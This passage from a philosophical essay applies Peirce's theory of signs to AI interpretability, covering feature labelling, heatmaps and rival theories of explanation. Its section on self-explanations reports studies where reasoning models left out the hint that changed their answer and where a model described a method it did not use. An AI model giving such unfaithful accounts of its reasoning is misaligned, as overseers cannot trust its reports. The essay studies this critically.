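A shared vocabulary is necessary for communication, but it provides no evidence about the model. The "ABAB" variable was just as easy to understand when the model had random weights. A shared vocabulary may even introduce a bias. Researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network can test only algorithms that someone has thought of, and they will find them if the map is flexible enough. Readers also assume that a familiar word has its ordinary meaning. The child's state may register only whether two faces have the same expression, but a reader who sees the label "same" will expect it to work for arrows too.

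A suitable vocabulary also may not always exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. They call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* and argue that research of this kind cannot succeed without it. If the principle is false for some model, readers of that model's explanations have to choose between a faithful mapping into terms they don't know and a readable one that leaves out or distorts what the model does.

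### What Peirce's terms supply

Several of these justifications have a counterpart in Peirce's account of signs, though none of the five papers above draws on it. The comparison in the table extends his terms to alignment maps.

| Licence | Nearest term | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal use | Index | Whether the model uses the connection |
| Limits on complexity | Ground, in part | How complicated the ground may be |
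| Generalization | Collateral experience, in part | How different the new inputs must be |
| Room for error | Immediate and dynamic object | Which cases are errors |
| Stability | Final interpretant, in part | Why agreement between models should count |
| Shared code | Symbol and collateral experience | Whether the code fits the model |

A weathercock is an index of the wind even if nobody looks at it. In the same sense, D₁ is an index of whether a and b match. Being an index is therefore closer to Harding's first condition than to her second, which is use. Use involves an effect of the sign, which Peirce would have assigned to the interpretant, and it is disputed whether a later layer of a network can have an interpretant.

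The concept of ground contributes more, because it requires whoever offers a mapping to say in what respect the model's state stands for the variable. For the hand-built network, the answer is that h₁ and h₂ are equal when the first pair matches and that the later layers respond to the difference. For a map like the one in Sutter's proof, the only answer is that the table pairs this state with that value. The state then stands for the variable by stipulation, as a word does, so the mapping is a symbol that whoever offers it presents as an index. This reliance on stipulation explains what is wrong with the stone and the random language models better than the maps' complexity does. A complicated map may have a good ground, as it does in the recurrent networks that store position in the size of a vector, and the very simple map for the circuit with the idle unit has a bad one.

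To identify the ground of a mapping, a researcher needs evidence from outside it, beyond an accuracy score, such as how the model handles unfamiliar names, how it changes under further training, or how much simpler the mapping becomes as the model learns. This is roughly what Peirce meant by collateral experience. He introduced the notion to explain how a person can understand a sign at all, and it does not specify how much outside evidence is enough. The theory of signs also sets no numerical limit on a mapping's complexity. Both standards have to come from statistics and from experiments on how networks encode information.

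## Whether a machine can be the interpreter

The label "beak detector" came from a person who had looked through the photographs that activated the feature. Large models have far too many features for people to label this way, so researchers now often give the examples to a language model and have it write the label. Language models also write accounts of how they reached their own answers. In both cases a machine receives signs and produces a further sign, which is the role the theory gave to a person. If only people can be interpreters, a program that labels thousands of features isn't interpreting them, and its labels mean nothing until somebody reads them. Even if machines can be interpreters too, what they write may still be false.

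### What an interpretant requires

*Not Minds, but Signs* (Picca, 2025) argues that language models recombine signs for human readers. A model has no perception or experience of anything outside language, so it has no access to the object. It uses statistical associations to produce sequences of words, and these sequences are sign vehicles whose interpretants arise when people read them. In Picca's example, a prompt asks for Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence in the style of a comedian at a high school. The model usually answers with jokes and casual language. The text is like a musical score that leaves decisions to the performer, and its meaning depends on the prompt and the reader as well as the model.

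The premise about access to the object is most convincing for a model trained only on text. A model that also processes photographs has a causal connection with birds, as the junco classifier did. Picca could reply that a causal connection is not experience, but his argument would then rest on experience rather than access. He also calls the models "semiotic agents" and allows that people can treat their outputs as interpretive acts, which fits poorly with the claim that interpretation happens only in the reader.

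Barbosa (2026) goes further in *Hermenêutica dos Signos e Algoritmos* ("Hermeneutics of signs and algorithms"). (This Barbosa is a legal scholar, not the one who extended the message template.) He starts from Peirce's statement that a sign stands for something to *someone*, and argues that this someone must have a body, a history and a situation in the world. In his view, a language model only calculates which words are likely to follow others, so it imitates *semiosis*, Peirce's word for the action of signs, without performing it.

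Two of Barbosa's supporting arguments are weak. He contrasts the open-endedness of interpretation with the machine's finished answers, but a user can return an answer to the model and ask for a revision. He also questions whether a model can interpret when nobody understands how it reached its result. By that standard, radiologists don't interpret X-rays, since nobody can trace a diagnosis through a radiologist's brain. Barbosa concedes that a model may generate chains of "artificial interpretants", but dismisses them because they have no basis in lived experience. His argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that interpretation requires lived experience. His practical worry, that people will shift responsibility for diagnoses and court decisions onto machines, is reasonable whether or not the argument succeeds.

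Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, treat the model as an interpreter in a qualified sense. The prompt is the sign vehicle. Its immediate object is the user's intention as the prompt expresses it, and its dynamic object is the larger subject the user wants to reach. The interpretant is the model's processing of the prompt together with its output, which becomes a new sign vehicle for the user. They accept that the model matches statistical patterns without conscious understanding, but they still count this as interpretation because the model's response depends on what kind of sign the prompt is. "Write a love letter to the moon" and a request to summarize the moon's effect on tides both mention the moon, but they lead to very different texts.

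Friedman and Thellefsen (2025) defend a similar view in *The Peircean Theory of AI*. They define the interpretant by its function, as a response that connects a sign with its object. A system that recommends research papers, for example, forms interpretants of a user's behaviour without understanding the user's preferences. But they call the machine's semiosis incomplete because the machine does not genuinely reflect on its own methods of interpretation, whereas Peirce held that inquiry must be able to correct itself.

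| If an interpretant requires | A language model |
|---|---|
| Lived experience | Has none, so it forms no interpretants |
| Access to the object from outside language | Fails if trained only on text; less clear with images or instruments |
| A response that concerns the object because of the sign | Often succeeds |
| The ability to correct its own interpretations | Succeeds in part |

These writers disagree mainly about which condition belongs in the definition. None of them disputes that language models calculate or claims that the models are conscious.

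Peirce's own usage favours the broader definitions. In a letter to Welby in December 1908, he defined a sign by its effect "upon a person", but immediately called these words "a sop to Cerberus", added because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. Barbosa therefore can't cite Peirce to support requiring a human interpreter, though someone might defend the requirement on other grounds.

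The broader conception needs a limit, or the warmth of a stone would be an interpretant of the sun. The third condition in the table supplies one. Suppose the pneumonia classifier raises its score when it detects a metal marker, because the marker accompanied disease in its training data. The higher score concerns disease, and it does so because of the marker, so the classifier has interpreted the marker in this weak sense. Suppose the hospital then begins to use the same marker for every patient. A radiologist who hears about the change will stop treating the marker as a sign of illness, but the classifier will go on raising its score until someone retrains it, so under the fourth condition it was only reacting. A language model is somewhere in between. If the prompt mentions the hospital's new practice, the model may well write that the marker is no longer evidence, but the correction normally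 lasts only as long as that text stays in its input.

### Kelly on citations and Levin on threshold units

Two further arguments don't depend on what an interpretant is, though they seem to belong to this dispute. In *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, Kelly reasons from how language models learn. Training compresses a huge collection of texts by encoding what recurs in them. The form of a citation recurs constantly, so a model learns where a phrase such as "Smith (2019) shows that" is likely to appear. The link between this phrase and what Smith wrote is a fact about one text, and Kelly argues that compression doesn't preserve it as a link. A scholar who has read Smith can retrace the path from the claim to the evidence, whereas a model that writes the same words has produced a likely continuation. Kelly infers a *Grounding Ceiling*, meaning that better prediction can make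 a model's claims more accurate but can't by itself make them the product of a process that follows the evidence.

Kelly's claim is about the process that produces a citation, not the citation's accuracy, so the fact that models often cite papers correctly doesn't refute it. But this also makes the claim less surprising, because a process that consults no sources won't be grounded in them, however large the model becomes. Kelly treats a search tool that fetches Smith's paper as a separate mechanism added to the model, so the ceiling doesn't apply in the same way to the many systems that have such a tool.

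Kelly takes the word "indexical" from the philosopher David Kaplan, who used it for expressions such as "here", whose reference depends on the context. Kelly leaves open whether a model's internal states can refer to things in the world. One could accept his argument and still hold any of the views in the table.

The argument about what training preserves of its sources doesn't settle the case of self-explanations. Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes, recommends a call to the caregiver and adds, "because the blood pressure has risen for three days". This sentence has the form of pointing, which the model learned from human explanations. But Smith's paper is outside the model, while the computation behind the recommendation took place inside it, moments before it wrote the explanation. Whether that computation can influence the explanation depends on how the network works.

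Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, makes a claim about the smallest part of a network. A *threshold unit* multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the rule

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5

gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical AND. Levin calls such a unit a symbol because it states a definite proposition. Geometrically, the unit draws a straight line between the points where the output is 1 and those where it is 0. No line can do this for XOR.

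Levin then considers units with thousands of inputs. A theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965 gives the number of ways in which one unit can divide N points into two classes, if the points have no special alignment. With n adjustable numbers, counting the threshold as one of them, the number is

C(N, n) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to n−1,

out of 2ᴺ possible divisions. A unit with two inputs has n = 3, which gives 14 of the 16 divisions of four points. The missing two are XOR and its opposite. With n = 1,000, suitable weights exist for practically every division of 1,800 points, exactly half of the divisions of 2,000 points, and about 1 in 100,000 of those of 2,200 points. (Levin describes 2,000 points as within reach for virtually any division, which is too generous.) Since a suitable dividing surface nearly always exists below this limit, Levin argues that the unit no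 longer states a proposition. It indicates a direction whose meaning depends on where the data lie, as a weathervane's does on the wind, so it has become an index. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) likewise credits the geometry of such spaces with making indexical meaning workable on a large scale.

The mathematics doesn't support this change of sign type. Cover's theorem counts what a unit could do with *some* choice of weights, but a trained unit has one fixed set. It responds differently to different inputs, but so does the AND unit. If an engineer connects the AND unit to the two sensors of the burglar alarm, its output is an index of a break-in, because an intruder causes it. The same unit in a circuit diagram is a symbol for AND. The unit has two inputs in both cases, so whether it is an index depends on its connection to the sensors, not on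 the number of dimensions.

Kelly argues that language models lose indexical structure, while Levin argues that their units are indices. The two claims are compatible because Kelly is referring to the link between a statement and its source, and Levin to a unit's response to its input. Levin doesn't discuss interpretants, and his argument doesn't depend on them, since a sign can be an index without having a reader.

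### How a language model labels features

Automated labelling puts a machine in the interpreter's place in a way that researchers can measure. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual three-model procedure. The *subject* is the model whose features need labels, the *explainer* writes the labels, and the *evaluator* scores them. The subjects were two fairly small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, whose features came from sparse autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini was both explainer and evaluator.

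1. Software searches a large collection of text for the passages that activate a feature most strongly.
2. It gives the explainer some of these passages, with the activating words marked, and a few examples of the task.
3. The explainer writes a description of what the passages have in common.
4. The evaluator receives the description and uses it to predict which texts activate the feature, or to write new ones that should.
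5. Software compares these results with the feature's actual activations.

In the second step, one existing method gives the explainer five passages with a number for each word's activation, while another gives it twenty passages as ordinary text with the activating words marked.

The scores test different qualities of a label. *Detection* measures whether the evaluator can tell activating passages from random ones. If it recognizes a share *a* of the activating passages and correctly rejects a share *b* of the others, the score is the balanced accuracy, (*a* + *b*)/2. For *clarity*, the evaluator writes new passages that fit the label, and software checks whether they activate the feature more than random text does. For *faithfulness*, researchers strengthen or remove the feature while the subject continues a random text, and the evaluator judges whether the label fits the resulting change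 in the continuation.

A label can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose a feature responds to the verb "cover" when it means reporting the news. The label "journalists covering a famine" is too narrow. If an evaluator using it recognizes 4 of 10 activating passages and rejects all 10 random ones, its detection score is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. But its clarity is high, because any passage the evaluator writes about journalists covering a famine will activate the feature. The label "the word cover" is too broad. An evaluator using it might recognize all 10 activating passages and accept only one of the 10 random ones, for a detection score of 0.95, but its clarity is lower if the evaluator writes passages about bed covers, which don't activate the feature.

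Boggust and colleagues wanted to know whether a stricter language would produce better labels. They surveyed thousands of features and designed a small formal language with three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string of characters, a *lexeme* matches all the forms of a word, and a *field* matches a category, such as colours. Labels can combine these elements and restrict them to a context. For example, the label for the journalism feature is the lexeme "cover" in the context "journalism". The explainer learned the language from a short definition and a few examples.

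They tested 100 features per layer in each of three sets. The structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary prose, though only some of the measures passed a statistical test showing that the labels were no worse. Clarity passed in all three sets, but detection passed in only one. The structured labels were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two prose methods. For one feature, the prose label was "the presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", and the structured label was the symbol "54".

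These scores do not depend on whether the explainer understands anything. The explainer receives passages and produces a sign whose object is the feature, and the evaluator's predictions about that object can be right or wrong. Barbosa could call the whole procedure calculation, and Thellefsen and colleagues could call it a chain of interpretants, but both would have to accept the same scores.

The procedure also gives a label some of the character of an index, though the label is still a symbol. Unlike a name that a researcher chose once, an automated label can follow changes in the network. If someone retrains the network and runs the procedure again, the software selects new passages, and the label may change with them.

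A high score doesn't guarantee that people can use the label, because the score measures the label's effect on one reader, the evaluator. When the same model writes and evaluates the labels, the two roles share a vocabulary, including any odd associations. In an extreme case, a nonsense word could lead the evaluator to the right passages and score well, yet mean nothing to a person. Structured labels limit this risk because their elements have fixed definitions, but only tests with human readers can show whether a label avoids it.

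Boggust and colleagues therefore also ran a user study, which found that structured labels helped people build accurate mental models of features. Their 2026 conference slides on *Semantic Regexes* compare structured and prose labels for a feature that responds to forms of "expect" followed by "to". The prose label stated that the phrase "expected to" often indicates anticipation. Someone relying on it might wrongly suppose that the feature would be inactive in a sentence that discusses the phrase but anticipates nothing. The structured label names only the words, so it gives no reason to make this mistake.

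### When a model explains itself

A self-explanation is harder to test because the sign and its object come from the same model. In the example of the patient's notes, the rising blood pressure may have led to the recommendation, and the internal states that carried this influence may also have led the model to cite it. Or the model may have cited blood pressure because people who recommend such calls usually mention it, whatever led to this recommendation. The explanation could be worded identically in both cases, and in the second it could still be true by luck.

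Researchers can detect some failures by planting an influence on a model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently, but the result shows that a detailed, step-by-step account can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

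Other evidence comes from inside the network. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites research in which a model sometimes represented the correct answer before it wrote the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it. Kelly takes this to suggest that written reasoning can be a rationalization. The finding is suggestive but not conclusive, since a model might form a tentative answer early and then use the written steps to check it.

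In a clearer example, from a 2025 study that Kelly cites, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a good, plausible explanation of addition, but it is not how the model calculated the sum. The explanation probably came from the many human texts that describe carrying.

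A high rate of acknowledgement would not be enough to make self-explanations trustworthy. A model that always wrote "I was influenced by the hint" would score 100% on the test by Chen and colleagues, and its statement would carry no information. One also needs the cases in which the hint was present but made no difference. A better measure is

D = P(mention | hint changed the answer) − P(mention | hint made no difference),

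which is 0 for the model that always mentions the hint. If a model mentioned hints in 60% of the first kind of case and 10% of the second, D would be 0.5, and a mention would be real evidence of influence.

Even then, the explanation may not come from the computation that produced the answer. A prominent hint is more likely to change the answer, and its prominence alone makes it more likely to appear in the explanation. To tell whether the explanation comes from that computation or from rereading the prompt, researchers would have to keep the prompt the same and intervene on the internal states through which the hint affects the answer. If blocking the hint's influence changes the answer back to what it was without the hint, but the model still writes that it followed the hint, the explanation came from reading the prompt.

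A change in the explanation is also not enough to show that the explanation is an index of the computation behind the answer. Suppose researchers strengthen the state that stands for blood pressure, and the model begins to cite blood pressure as its reason. The intervention may only have made the model more likely to mention blood pressure in any text it writes. A stricter test would leave the state active but cut its connection to the recommendation. If the model still gave blood pressure as its reason, it would be citing a state that was active but had not contributed to the recommendation. To be an index, a self-explanation has to depend on which states produced the answer.

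This condition is about causes inside the model, so researchers can test it without settling whether the model understands its own words. Understanding would not guarantee that the condition holds, either. People have all the lived experience that Barbosa asks for, yet they still confidently give mistaken reasons for their own choices.

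## Semiotic accounts compared with other theories of explanation

Whether a self-explanation is an index is a question about causes. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether an explanation has to give causes, and they have also disagreed about whether its recipient matters. Their theories compete with semiotics as accounts of what a heatmap does, as do three newer theories about communication, representation and content.

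The patient with the metal marker is a good test case for all of these accounts. Her heatmap highlighted the marker rather than the infected lung. Suppose again that her score z was 0.4, which gives a probability of about 60%, and that the marker's cell contributed 1 to that score.

### Laws, mechanisms, interventions and contrasts

| Theory | What explains the score | What makes it correct | The reader's part |
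|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from laws (Hempel) | A deduction of 0.4 from the pixel values and the network's equations | True premises, a valid deduction and a law that the deduction needs | None |
| Causal mechanism (Salmon, the new mechanists) | The chain of operations that leads from the pixels to the score | The parts exist and affect one another as described | Choosing the level of detail |
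| Intervention (Woodward) | The score's dependence on the marker, without which it would be −0.6 | The score does change in this way when someone intervenes | Choosing which changes to ask about |
| Answer to a contrastive question (van Fraassen) | "The marker", if the question is why this image scored higher than one without a marker | The answer is true, relevant, and favours this outcome over the alternatives | Supplying the alternatives and deciding what is relevant |

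Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law. The pixel values and the classifier's equations do imply the patient's score. But one can also use the same equation to deduce the marker's contribution from the score. The constant b and the other 48 cells together contribute −0.6, so if the score is 0.4, the marker's cell must have contributed 1. This deduction is valid, but the score doesn't explain the marker's contribution. Philosophers usually make the point with a flagpole, whose height one can calculate from the length of its shadow, although the shadow doesn't explain the height.

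Sign theory does not distinguish the two directions of explanation either. A high score is a sign that the X-ray came from a portable machine, and a portable machine is a sign that the score will be high. The machine helps to explain the score, but not the other way round. Similarly, a falling barometer is an excellent sign of a storm but does not explain it. Peirce's triad is therefore not a complete theory of explanation, because a sign can stand for something without explaining it. A heatmap helps to explain a score only if it stands for something the score depends on.

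Causal theories supply the missing direction. Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that an explanation shows how an event fits into the world's causal processes and their interactions. The *new mechanists*, who mostly study biology, require an explanation to identify the parts of a system and the activities by which they regularly produce a phenomenon, as a textbook diagram of protein synthesis does. For the X-ray, this means tracing how the model's layers turn the pixels into the score. A diagram of these steps would be an icon in Peirce's terms, and on the mechanists' view its correctness would not depend on anyone understanding it.

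In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward holds that an explanation must allow people to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This requirement settles the direction of explanation, because changing the marker's contribution changes the score, but changing the number on the screen does not affect the marker. It also shows that the phrase "without the marker" is ambiguous. A developer can set the cell's contribution to zero, which gives −0.6, or paint over the marker in the image, which may also alter neighbouring cells. The hospital can instead take the patient to the X-ray room, which changes the scanner and probably the patient's posture as well. These three interventions may give different scores. Peirce's notion of ground also requires people to specify how a sign stands for its object, but it provides no procedure for finding out which dependence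 is real.

Bas van Fraassen's theory, from *The Scientific Image* (1980), is the nearest of the four to semiotics because it gives the questioner an essential part. He analyses a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the fact in question, X is a set of alternatives that includes P, and R is the relation that makes an answer relevant. Suppose the patient in the next bed also had a portable X-ray with the same marker, which also contributed 1, but scored only −0.5. If b is the constant for both images, the difference between the scores is

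z₁ − z₂ = (1/N) Σ [M₁(u,v) − M₂(u,v)] = 0.9,

and the marker drops out of the sum. It is a good answer to "why did she score higher than a patient without a marker?" and no answer to "why did she score higher than her neighbour?". A single heatmap doesn't show which question it suits, as Elisha and colleagues found for husky and shih-tzu.

Van Fraassen's theory is more exact than anything in Peirce about what readers want to know, but it leaves out what they do with the answer. The radiologist who takes the warm patch for disease near the shoulder may have misread a true and relevant answer. Philip Kitcher and Salmon pointed out another weakness in 1987. Without limits on R, someone can declare the positions of the planets relevant, and the theory then counts them as explaining the score. Unrestricted mappings from a network to an algorithm cause the same problem, and neither van Fraassen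 nor Peirce provides the limits.

### Whether networks are already explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that people who call neural networks unexplainable have overlooked older theories of explanation. Their example is an 18-layer breast density classifier from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, trained on 41,479 mammograms. When it sorted test images into four categories, it agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of them, and agreement was 90% in clinical use. Erasmus and colleagues claim that a deduction from the classifier's weights explains why it classified one image as dense, and that facts about its training explain statistically why it is usually right. Salmon's theory and the new mechanists' theory apply to its units and the signals between them.

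They add that complexity can't make something less explainable. If a result x follows from a law L and observations E, and the laws L₁ to Lₙ together imply L, then x also follows from L₁ to Lₙ and E. The longer explanation is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws. In their view, understanding something requires an explanation of it, but one can have an explanation without understanding it, because understanding also depends on the reader. So the familiar claim that accurate networks are less explainable should be that their explanations are harder to understand.

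This is where interpretation comes in. Erasmus and colleagues define it as something people do to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one, and they draw three distinctions:

- A *partial* interpretation explains the same fact in a new way. A *total* one changes the fact as well as the premises and the reasoning, for instance by putting "radiologically white tissue" in place of an obscure variable v throughout.
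- An interpretation is *local* if the facts it explains are a subset of those the original explained, and *global* if it covers them all. If a network computes |x|, someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler rule f(x) = x.
- An *approximative* interpretation replaces the network f with a more understandable function g that has similar outputs, so that ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx is small. An *isomorphic* one preserves the structure in a more familiar form. A decision tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes, but accurate trees tend to be very large.

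Erasmus and colleagues classify heatmapping as local and approximative. The map over the marker is local, and it is partial because it explains the same score in a new way. But it isn't an approximation, because its cells add up to the exact score. It isn't isomorphic to the original either, because nobody can recover the separate channels from their sum. Goguen's semiotic morphisms do cover such mappings, which preserve one thing exactly and drop others.

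The idea of turning one explanation into another resembles Peirce's idea that an interpretant may be a further sign. The semiotic account adds the step at which the series reaches a person, who forms a belief or acts. Erasmus and colleagues leave that step to others and acknowledge that judging whether an interpretation succeeded requires first deciding which features of an explanation provide understanding. Semiotics does not identify those features either. The two accounts are compatible, so a designer could use the typology to describe how an explanation was changed and Peirce's terms to describe its effect on the reader.

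In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim about explainability is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the prediction, because every prediction has a source. It is false if the claim is that people can always give a true description of that source. In Peirce's terms, the first reading is about an object and the second is about a sign. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean explanations as scientists give them, so they need to defend the second reading. Páez has three main objections to that reading.

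The first is that Hempel's laws must be general, whereas a list of weights describes one custom-made artefact. This is right about Hempel. The equation for z holds for every X-ray anyone might feed into that network, but it isn't a law of nature. Woodward's theory requires only that a relation hold under some range of interventions, so the equation can serve in an explanation as it stands.

The second objection is that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, so nobody can check whether a description of them is true. This is a real obstacle for a hospital that bought the software and can see only its scores, but a developer who has the file of weights doesn't have to infer them from the data.

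Páez also objects that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy. The signals are numbers, and although the computer's electronics are causal, each run may use different physical parts. This objection counts against Salmon's theory, which requires continuous physical processes, but much less against Woodward's, because researchers can change activations in a running network and the outputs change. Páez says that Woodward's theory would suit networks better. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, which they regard as a matter of quality that has no bearing on whether something is explainable.

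Páez maintains that saying a network is reliable adds nothing about how it reached a prediction. He is right about single predictions, but Zech and colleagues explained a success rate statistically by tracing it to unequal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. Their explanation is convincing because they changed the rates and observed the effect, so it fits Woodward's account of explanation better than Hempel's.

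Páez recommends giving up the word "explanation" here and aiming for understanding, which he treats as an ability. People understand a system to the extent that they can use what they know about it, for example to predict the effect of a change, to repair the system or to exploit it. He borrows Catherine Elgin's phrase to say that a surrogate model only has to be "true enough" for its purpose. He supports his view with experiments. In one, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps gave participants very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images. In another, by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people identify the factor that had decided a system's advice but didn't help them predict its advice in new situations, and counterfactual examples helped with neither task.

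Peirce would have found this view congenial, since an interpretant may be an action, and in a manuscript of 1907 he argued that the ultimate effect of a concept is a habit. The two accounts conflict over truth. Suppose a classifier responds to the marker on portable X-rays, but a surrogate describes it as flagging cloudy lungs. If nearly all patients with cloudy lungs at this hospital have portable X-rays, a radiologist who believes the surrogate will predict almost every flag correctly. By the standard of success she understands the classifier well, although she is wrong about what it responds to. Páez could answer that she would fail on an X-ray of healthy lungs with the marker pasted into the corner, so she understands the classifier only to a degree. That is a good answer, but the reason for including this test is that the classifier does respond to the marker. Deciding which successes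 count therefore still requires a true belief about the object, which here is the classifier.

### Explanation as communication

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, separates explanation from access to the model even more sharply. She builds on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who denied that communication carries a thought from one mind to another. In his view, each person makes sense of what others say in their own way. When someone asks us to explain an action, we give reasons that fit the situation rather than disclose the connections of our neurons. Esposito concludes that a machine can explain itself in the same way, by reformulating what it did in terms its user can work with. The reformulation may use different information from the computation, and it succeeds if the user understands enough "to respond, object, elaborate".

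On this view, almost any intelligible answer could count as an explanation for the patient with the marker. Suppose she asks why the program thought she had pneumonia, and the hospital's software replies that it found cloudiness in her lower left lung. She objects and asks a radiologist to check, and the radiologist finds a real infection there. The exchange fully meets Esposito's standard, but the reply is false, since that lung *lowered* the score. Her right to object didn't help her, because the infection was real and only its role in the computation was invented.

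Esposito concedes that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that a system will be used well, and she assigns that problem to research on responsible AI. In this example, the problem arises before the system is used, because the explanation is wrong about how it works. She also calls it a double standard to require an account of a machine's inner workings when we accept people's reasons without one. But a practical reason to treat them differently is that developers can often meet the stricter demand. They can switch off part of a classifier and run it again on the same image, which nobody can do with a radiologist.

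*Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) applies Luhmann's three elements of communication to explanation software. *Information* is what the explainer selects from the model's operation, such as the contribution of each cell. *Utterance* is how it presents that selection, such as a coloured picture with a key. *Understanding* occurs when an observer distinguishes the information from the utterance and interprets the information, correctly or not. Esposito wants machines to take part in communication about their own processes, but Keenan and Sokol maintain that a computer can only simulate communication.

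Systems-theoretic accounts place understanding in social systems as well as in individual minds. Medicine, law and the economy use different criteria to decide how to act on a statement, so the same heatmap may lead to a treatment, a claim of negligence or a refusal to pay. This usefully corrects the semiotic examples, in which the interpreter is usually one person looking at a picture. A hospital's protocol for flagged X-rays is also an effect of the sign, and it may matter more than any radiologist's private belief.

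Users may not need an explanation when others have taken responsibility for a system. Keenan and Sokol observe that doctors rely on blood tests without asking how the machine works, because manufacturers, regulators and technicians have taken on that responsibility. Doctors could come to rely on a pneumonia classifier in the same way, but the people who certify it would still have to find out whether it relies on markers. They could hardly do so from reformulations that don't depend on the model's computation. So Esposito is probably right that an individual reader can do without transparency, but the people who certify the model can't.

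Esposito also contrasts Luhmann's idea of communication with a tradition in which it means sharing a thought, and she places the semiotician Umberto Eco in that tradition. The contrast doesn't apply to Peirce, for whom two people may form different interpretants of the same sign. Peirce differs from Luhmann mainly over the object. Keenan and Sokol write that there is no one true explanation in each case, only a range of possible selections. Peirce could agree that a sign presents its object in only some respects. But for him the dynamic object constrains every selection, and a selection that attributes the high score to the lung is wrong even if an entire hospital acts on it without difficulty.

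### Representation with a key

Of all the rivals, the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen have a theory that most resembles the semiotic one. Their book *Modelling Nature* (2020) is about how scientific models represent, and the theory's name, DEKI, comes from its four conditions. The heatmap over the marker meets all of them:

- *Denotation*: the map refers to the classifier's computation on one X-ray, which is its *target*.
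- *Exemplification*: the map has many properties but draws attention to only some, such as the warm colour in one corner. Its width in pixels is irrelevant.
- *Keying up*: a *key* K converts the exemplified properties P₁ to Pₙ into properties Q₁ to Qₘ that the target might have, so that "red in this cell" becomes "this cell raised the score".
- *Imputation*: whoever uses the map attributes at least one of the Qs to the target.

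The representation is accurate if the target has the imputed properties, but it can be inaccurate and still represent the target. A key is often much less obvious than resemblance would suggest. Frigg and Nguyen discuss a machine that the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949, in which water running through transparent tanks and pipes represents the flow of money through an economy. Its key converts a volume of water into a sum of money.

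This key is a mapping rule, and DEKI describes it better than Peirce does. DEKI also shows which part of an interpretation is wrong. The radiologist who sees disease near the shoulder has the wrong target. A colleague who thinks red regions lowered the score has the right target but the wrong key. If the software has a bug, someone who reads the map correctly has the right target and key but makes a false imputation.

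The semiotic account adds two things to DEKI. The first is the connection that makes a sign an index. An overlay made from random numbers could happen to match the true map for this patient. Under the DEKI conditions, someone who uses it as a heatmap has an accurate representation, but nobody should trust it, because it would have looked the same if the classifier had relied on the lung. The second is the interpretant. DEKI requires people to choose a key and attribute properties, but it doesn't address how a representation affects a reader who never learned the key or who draws a further conclusion from the representation.

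DEKI and semiotics agree almost completely about the heatmap, but neither explains why one key is better than another. Frigg and Nguyen intend DEKI as a general framework in which scientists fill in the key for each kind of model. The key for a city map includes its scale, which is well known, whereas finding the key for a feature in a neural network is most of the research.

### What a score is about

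Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, after which her bank rejects her mortgage application. They ask what makes "550" a statement about her creditworthiness when nothing in the program's calculations looks like creditworthiness. They answer with a form of *externalism*, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers leads back to an occasion when someone gave that person the name, even if the latest speaker has false beliefs about that person. SmartCredit took part in no naming ceremony, so Cappelen and Dever look for an equivalent in its training. People labelled past borrowers as high or low risk, and a scoring function rewarded the program for matching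 the labels, which *anchors* its output to the property of being high risk.

By the same reasoning, the pneumonia classifier's output is about pneumonia, because training rewarded the classifier for matching "pneumonia" labels. If it gives a healthy patient a high score because of a metal marker, the output is a false report about pneumonia rather than a true report about a portable machine. This reasoning helps us decide which of a network's responses are errors, because the history of the labels doesn't depend on what the network responds to.

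The answer is less definite when the labels are imperfect. Software labelled the NIH images by searching radiologists' reports, so the property the positive cases strictly share is that the software found pneumonia in the report. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar case, in which a programmer mislabels three borrowers. One version of their theory anchors the output to the property that the labelled cases share, and another to the property that the labeller had in mind.

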